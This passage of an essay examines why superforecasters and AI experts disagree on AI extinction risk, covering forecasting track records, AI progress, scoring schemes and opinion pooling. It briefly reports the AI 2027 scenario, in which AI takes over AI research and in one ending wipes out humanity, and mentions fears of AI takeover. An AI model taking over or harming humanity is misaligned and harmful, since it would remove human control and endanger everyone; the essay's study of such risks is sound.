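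The study's weaknesses limit this conclusion. It had only 22 participants, and when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the answers to see how much depended on chance, only a few cruxes reliably kept their high rankings. The organisers also chose people with strong opinions. The sceptics had already taken part in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so the study tested persuasion on people who had resisted it once. Someone who starts at 3% might be easier to move in either direction.

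Recruiting through the funder's staff may have brought in concerned participants who were unusually committed to their view. It should also have brought in good advocates, which makes it more significant that the sceptics were not persuaded. Participants earned an hourly wage whatever they forecast, so they had little financial incentive to revise their original estimates.

The timing of the discussions may matter most, because the sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the AI models of early 2023 could do much less than today's. The later rise in superforecasters' LEAP forecasts suggests that they may have needed better evidence, rather than better discussion, to change their minds.

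### What has happened to the cruxes?

One crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. It appears to have resolved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under the question's rules, a panel must decide whether the key pieces came from prompting an AI system. Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude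 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that they did.

AI has helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The participants had also estimated what they would think of AI risk if it happened. The median sceptic gave 0.12% and the median concerned participant 20%, the same figures with which they finished the project, so by their own estimates the event does almost nothing to settle their dispute.

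Another question was whether an AI system in 2030 will forecast more accurately than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. The sceptics gave this a 19% chance and the concerned group 33%. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that some of the scores are weak evidence of skill, because no forecaster in the comparison reliably beat the market prices they had received. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professional forecasters still beat AI systems in a tournament from January to April 2026. Still, AI is already close enough that both groups' estimates for 2030 now look too low.

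No later adversarial collaboration on AI risk seems to have published participants' estimates from before and after. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest trying again with fewer people who work well together, more research support, and more time in person. A cheaper experiment would be to ask the original 22 participants for new estimates now. In 2023 they recorded how they would respond if AI solved a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, so the organisers could check whether people update as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt it, because concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks when governments began to take notice.

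## Whose forecasts have been more accurate so far, and what does that show about long-run risk?

Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate overall on the forecasts from 2022 and 2025 that can now be checked. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but superforecasters did so by more. Experts therefore have the better record on the speed of AI progress, though it is much less clear that this makes them more reliable about extinction.

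### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

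The two groups did not do equally well on AI. This table gives the probability that each had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
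| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts' view of AI. But the same improvements in language models led to all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee those improvements would underestimate all four. Treating the results as a single event gives a ratio of about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios, which is probably closer to the actual strength of the evidence.

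Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had also predicted faster progress than superforecasters on AI, where they turned out to be more accurate. Some of their success on AI may come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, although the two fields have different specialists.

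Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

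AI has also exceeded several forecasts from LEAP, the institute's newer panel. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these and other predictions with 18 months of results. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and is a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
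| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above every group's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

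The forecasts of task length come from LEAP's eighth wave. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey on 20 April 2026, the record on METR's test was 1.5 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that record before the survey closed three weeks later. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of the year and thinks that is on track.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. The ranking is informal because Todd chose which forecasts to compare and graded some of his own, but the gaps in the table are too large to depend on the grading.

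Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If AI's score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but many people would expect the next step after 10% to be 12%.

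The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September, and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

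*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has so far been one of the most accurate forecasts. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Todd cites the project's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But revenue has grown faster. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then.

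The scenario's writers made the 70–90% estimate themselves. They had based the story on the dates they considered most likely, which were earlier than their median dates, so they should have expected roughly this result, with the world moving slightly slower than the story. Only the scenario's opening has been tested so far. In one of its two endings AI wipes out humanity, and an accurate revenue forecast is little evidence about whether that will happen.

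Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because good forecasters have underestimated it every year with methods that work on other subjects. This is slightly overstated, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were basically right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other tests. They were 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly. An event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, and errors with a common cause, such as the change of trend in 2024, shouldn't count as many separate failures. Still, nearly all the large errors in both 2022 and 2025 were underestimates.

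### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Sceptics about AI risk often argue that society adopts technology slowly even when the technology improves fast. The economic figures so far are consistent with that argument, but forecasters who are concerned about AI risk mostly predicted little economic effect by 2026 too.

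Superforecasters have also kept their skill in politics. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), from their company, Good Judgment, compares their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket's prices. On the day before the election, the superforecasters had the better average Brier score whether the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska (0.086 against 0.101) or the Republican did (0.108 against 0.130). Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, since a national swing affects them all, and the company has an interest in the result. But the superforecasters' errors on AI don't seem to reflect a general decline in their forecasting.

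In the largest study of platform crowds, *The knowability of the future* (*PNAS*, October 2026), Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about one million resolved questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, on subjects from business to geopolitics. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, even soon after a question opened, when forecasters had little information. Tabarrok (2026) calls the result unsurprising in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

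Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative, as Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* A market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict the winner. Its average squared error would be 0.25. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in each game and was wrong 1% of the time would be worse calibrated, but its error would be only 0.01. The study partly addresses this problem. It found that the platforms' accuracy improved as events approached, mainly because forecasters became better at telling which events would happen.

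NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those involving elections. Technology is a much broader category than AI, so this result need not conflict with the record on AI. Many technology contracts are bets on whether a product or achievement will arrive by a deadline, and delays are common. The XPT's participants were likewise too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture but too pessimistic about AI progress. Using the study to lower every technology forecast would probably have made most of the recent AI forecasts worse.

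### Does being right about speed mean being right about danger?

One reason to think so is that most forecasters consider a catastrophe more likely if progress is faster. LEAP's experts estimated the risk for 2100 to be five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A forecaster who underestimated the probability of rapid progress should therefore raise their estimate of the risk too. The error may also have come from misunderstanding the technology. Someone who thought in 2022 that language models were mostly hype made that mistake, and may have dismissed arguments about the technology's dangers for the same reason.

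The XPT's results don't support this idea. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and the result might have been different if the test had used only the AI questions.

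People can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about the risk of existential catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at roughly 90%, but their estimates of that risk differed by a factor of more than 100. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the other side did that AI would solve a famous maths problem by 2030, so their forecast for that milestone has been more accurate.

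Even a reader who thinks that accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction shouldn't change their estimate very much. A reader who initially trusts the XPT's experts and superforecasters equally would average their medians of 3% and 0.38% to get 1.7%. If the four AI results count as one surprise that favors the experts by 2.8 to 1, the weight on the experts rises from 50% to 74%, and the average rises to 2.3%. If the results count as four independent surprises, the experts get almost all the weight, and the average rises to just under their 3%, which is the highest it can go.

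The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress will rise ninefold, but if he hasn't, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' view will rise by only about 9%, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

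### Can anyone check an extinction forecast?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities are guesses that people have no special reason to believe. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use the frequency of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which other people can trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

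No forecaster can build up a track record on extinction. Suppose someone gives each of a series of independent disasters a 3% chance, the XPT experts' median for extinction from AI. If 3% is correct, the chance that none of n disasters happens is 0.97ⁿ, which first falls below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, when n is 99. It would take 99 questions without a disaster to show at that level that 3% is too high. For the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, it would take 787.

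We can test these extinction forecasts against only one future, and questions about extinction by 2050 and by 2100 are not independent. If people are still alive in 2100, that will raise the odds favouring a 0.38% forecast of extinction by that date over a 3% forecast by less than 3%.

Past long-range forecasts don't help much either. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to judge, that few forecasters had said how confident they were, and that it was usually impossible to tell whether their questions had been hard.

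Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the honest forecaster score better.

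These figures are so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between their questions obscure the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability p below 1%, where the cautious forecaster's expected squared error is higher by (0.01 − p)². By this calculation, about 100,000 questions are enough to detect the difference under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event that rare. The platforms have resolved around a million questions, so researchers could find out whether forecasters exaggerate ordinary small risks.

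A record of accurate forecasts would still not show how well forecasters judge the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because someone who has predicted these well in the past is more likely to do so again. But a milestone can be easy to forecast because it means so little. More than 1,300 Metaculus users together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, since the question tested only performance on graduate exams.

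### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

They wrote that if policymakers trust anyone's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because earlier research found that subject experts forecast less well. The XPT's results have since weakened that part of their argument, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts were more accurate on AI.

A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. They would probably answer, as they do in a footnote, that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a political view, so someone who thinks the burden lies with companies building a possibly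 dangerous technology can accept everything the essay says about probabilities and reach the opposite conclusion.

Another reader pointed out that any forecast of extinction, whether low or high, includes the forecaster's guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, the chance of extinction might stay low, but only because people would try to deflect it. Some LEAP panellists similarly expect early accidents to frighten governments into action, and a government that used their low estimates as a reason to do nothing would make those estimates wrong.

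Governments also have to choose a policy, and choosing not to act treats the risk as small. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including a negligible risk. The dispute between experts and superforecasters then matters only for some policies, depending on how much they sacrifice. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction but sacrifice 0.1% of everything at stake. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%, so both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% justify it. If the precaution would sacrifice 1%, it is worth taking only if the risk is above 2%, and the government has to choose which estimate to believe.

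## Which incentives could make one community answer to another?

Nobody can reward a correct forecast about 2100 soon enough for the reward to matter. Bets that pay the pessimist in advance are mostly loans, since the pessimist repays the money if the catastrophe doesn't happen. But a prediction of what superforecasters will say about extinction can be scored as soon as they say it. Several payment schemes use this idea, called intersubjective scoring. Other proposals reward forecasts of events that should come before a catastrophe, or use AI systems to carry information between groups.

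### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

People can also match each other's forecasts without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Including someone known to work hard whatever the others do solves this, but only if everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. In 2022, superforecasters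 and AI experts spent months on the same questions without reaching the same answers.

Reciprocal scoring can make two groups' published forecasts converge even if neither group changes its beliefs. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster dislikes being far from the truth (with weight α) and being far from other people's average forecast (with weight π, which depends on the prize). If each side of the adversarial collaboration knows what the other believes and is paid to match the other's forecast, the gap between their forecasts shrinks to α ÷ (α + 2π) of the gap between their beliefs. With equal weights, the sceptics would report 6.7% instead of 0.12%, and the concerned group 13.4% instead of 20%. A very large prize would bring both forecasts close to 10%.

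Rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters has worked well on ordinary questions. In one experiment, 1,284 online participants predicted outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June 2021, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the panel, and a third knew that winners would be drawn at random. Compared with the random-prize group's average error, the median participant's error was 0.53 standard deviations lower in the accuracy group, 0.52 lower in the panel-matching group and 0.34 lower in the random-prize group itself. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of possible outcomes, aiming for accuracy worked slightly better than predicting the panel. The questions had plenty of recent data, so participants trying to match the panel had an obvious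 reason to aim for the truth.

A second study shows that agreement can be misleading. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast of total deaths was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models, so they could have made the same errors. Seven of the 19 people who completed a later survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

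Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that the other team may lack. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams find most information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 1%, that rises to 61%. An AI company's unpublished test results, or an argument that takes weeks to understand, could easily be that hard to find.

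### The best predictors gave lower risks

The XPT used a version of reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compare the fifth of participants who predicted others best with everyone else in their group:

| Median risk of AI extinction by 2100 | Whole group | Best fifth at predicting others |
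|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. If they are also better at predicting events, their low estimates deserve extra weight.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so the score may partly measure how well people know that group. The best fifth of AI experts also had only five people in it.

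Both of the best predictors' medians are below the median of either whole group. Many of them must therefore have known that other people were more worried than they were, so holding typical opinions doesn't fully explain their success. They may have learned how superforecasters think and absorbed some of their scepticism, or people who were already sceptical may have found other sceptics easier to predict.

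Results on the tournament's resolved questions are evidence against treating the low risk estimates as more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. A rule that rewarded closeness to the superforecasters would have penalized a forecaster who correctly predicted that progress.

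### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to stop such scores from favouring the consensus. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. People earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

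*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the group chooses. The answer is surprisingly common if people had predicted 25%, and surprisingly uncommon if they had predicted 75%. Suppose a group is asked whether the risk of AI extinction by 2100 is above 1%. If everyone predicts that 25% will say yes and 50% do, each person who answers "yes" scores ln(0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 0.69, and each person who answers "no" scores ln(0.50 ÷ 0.75) = −0.41.

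Honesty is rewarded because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who is worried about AI expects worry to be more common than an unworried person does, and so expects the group to underestimate how many people are worried. They should therefore expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common, even if they think they are in a minority.

The proof depends on demanding conditions, which *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists. The group must be large and share a common prior that treats its members alike, and their opinions must be independent given the true state. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that honesty earns hardly more reward than lying when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same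 answer for different reasons. Both are likely with AI risk. Surveys have published the medians for years, and two people can both say "above 1%" because one fears an AI takeover and the other fears terrorists using AI to design a virus.

Karger and colleagues say there is some evidence that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys. It could therefore show whether reputational pressure distorts what superforecasters or safety researchers say. But if both groups already give their real opinions, it can't bring their views closer together.

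### A market that settles itself

The truth serum collects everyone's answers at once, and someone else has to combine them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that also combines them. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the market towards it. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they might otherwise try to mislead whoever came after them.

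If a forecaster moves the market from m to q, and the final forecast is r, they earn

r × ln(q/m) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − m)].

Suppose the market's forecast of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and Ann can raise it to 5% or 20%:

| Final forecast | Ann's score if she reports 5% | Ann's score if she reports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| 5% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Ann does best by reporting what she expects the final forecast to be on average. If everyone shares a prior, that is her honest opinion, because she has no reason to expect later forecasters to move the forecast in either particular direction. But if she believes the risk is 20% and knows that the sceptics after her will return the market to 1%, she does best by leaving it at 1% and not reporting her own estimate.

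Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when forecasters share a prior, are fully rational and have independent evidence. Their scheme also has the advantage of paying nothing to people who simply repeat the previous forecast. The researchers acknowledge that schemes that pay people by comparing their answers have had few real-world tests, with mixed results.

Reciprocal scoring, the Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets work best when forecasters have different information but would agree if they pooled it. But if forecasters disagree about AI because they have different priors, paying them to predict each other may teach them what the other side thinks without giving them a reason to believe it.

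### Linking the distant future to the next few years

Conditional questions, like those the adversarial collaboration used to look for cruxes, don't require the two sides to agree about anything in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute has extended them into conditional trees, in which each answer leads to further questions. One question might be whether AI can carry out long research projects, the next whether AI progress then speeds up, and the last whether a catastrophe follows. Organisers can reward accuracy on the early questions within a few years. They can't do that for the last one, but they can see where in the tree two people start to disagree.

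In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, as measured by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms is a fourfold increase. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

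| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each extreme social event | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The condition in the second row removes most of the disagreement about acceleration. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of 2.9 without it and 1.2 with it. Almost all of this narrowing comes from the superforecasters, so testing AI on long, open-ended research would be a good way to change their minds about the speed of AI progress. Testing it on day-long tasks would be much less useful, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on those by 2027.

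The two groups still disagreed about the four extreme events, which included global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. This is what would be expected if the groups had different priors but interpreted the evidence in the same way. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the same event often changed the two sides' odds by very different factors.

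The participants' explanations make this less certain. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. The two groups may therefore have been imagining different futures. The study also had only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could change a lot in a larger study.

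Conditional forecasts can give people a reputational reason to change their minds when the evidence arrives, but only if someone records the forecasts and asks the forecasters again.

### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as advice. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they are certain that masks save lives.

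The same could happen with AI regulation. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI is fairly dangerous or fairly safe, and that strict rules would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case:

| | Chance of strict rules | Risk without rules | Risk with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly dangerous | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

Suppose strict rules would halve the risk from AI, from 10% to 5% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it is relatively safe. Suppose also that the rules are more likely to pass if AI is dangerous, so the chance that it is dangerous is 80% if they pass and 20% if they don't. The risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1% if the rules pass and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% if they don't. A perfectly accurate conditional forecast would therefore make the rules look harmful, although they halve the risk.

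Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This question is directly about the policy's effect, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy, so the organisers have to go back to scoring forecasters against each other.

### The same question in every community

A much simpler reform would be for surveys, platforms and exchanges to ask some identical questions. One site's decision should settle all the versions, because two judges can read the same rules differently. Manifold already does this for some markets. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score*, a market on how well the best AI will do in a forecasting contest, resolves however Metaculus resolves its own question.

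Identical questions would let traders profit from price differences between exchanges without worrying that the contracts might resolve differently. They would also let researchers measure disagreement without guessing how much of it comes from wording. But they wouldn't remove the disagreement about extinction, because the XPT's participants already answered identical questions and still disagreed. A badly written question would also mislead every community at once.

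An exchange could also offer contracts on another community's opinion. For example, a contract might pay $1 if, at the end of next year, the median superforecaster on LEAP's panel puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 above 3%. Anyone who expected superforecasters to become more worried soon could profit within months, even though the catastrophe question would stay open until 2100. Organisers would have to keep the panel's membership fixed and stop panellists from betting on their own answers. The price would also be a forecast only of the superforecasters' opinion, and that opinion could be wrong.

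### Could AI forecasters carry the information?

People need weeks to learn another community's arguments, but an AI system can read them in minutes and answer questions from both sides. If it also had a good forecasting record, superforecasters and safety researchers might both have a reason to listen to it.

AI systems have recently caught up with strong human forecasters on ordinary questions. The July 2026 parity result covers systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's test, draws half its questions from data such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current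 information and combines several models' forecasts.

The human scores are from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

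It is also unclear how much the AI systems add to what people already know. None of the forecasters reliably beat the market prices they were shown on the platform questions, and Dominus calculates that 442 of 527 entries did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so these models got most of their accuracy from the market price and still did worse than the price alone.

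In a Metaculus contest with up-to-date human forecasts, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

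None of this shows that AI can forecast existential risk. Alexander argues that the main open problem is how AI's forecasting skill declines on less familiar kinds of questions. About a year before his November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

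The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times to measure the decision's true effect and compare it with the AI's forecast. AI also makes it practical to consider many possible causes at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a panel of people about. Forecasting skill in a game may not carry over to the real world, and researchers cannot replay the arrival of AGI as they can a saved game.

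### When the models agree with each other

If superforecasters and safety researchers both start consulting AI, their forecasts may converge because they are using the same source. The models behind different forecasting systems learn from much of the same text and often look up the same market prices. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. Any two of those sets that covered the same questions must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with each other. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right, although the correlations don't prove that the systems copied the prices.

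Treating such agreement as independent confirmation can produce absurd results. Suppose an AI's warning justifies multiplying the odds of a catastrophe by five. Someone who starts at 1% should move to about 5%. If they hear the same warning from ten similar models and count each separately, they will multiply the odds by almost ten million and become practically certain of disaster.

Adding more models doesn't solve this and can reduce accuracy. A team of all 274 AI systems in Metaculus's summer contest lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best lost by 0.26. A more useful design would give different models different evidence and hide market prices and other models' answers from each model until it had made its forecast. If the models still agreed, their agreement would be informative to both superforecasters and safety researchers.

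## Can the estimates be combined without agreement?

A government may have to choose an AI policy long before superforecasters and safety researchers agree about the risk. It can still pool their estimates, using a formula to combine several probabilities into one. Dietrich and List point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that people can accept a pooled figure as a compromise for group decisions while keeping their own opinions. But reasonable formulas can give very different answers.

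### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ is the first forecaster's probability, w₁ is their weight, and the weights add up to 1. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds:

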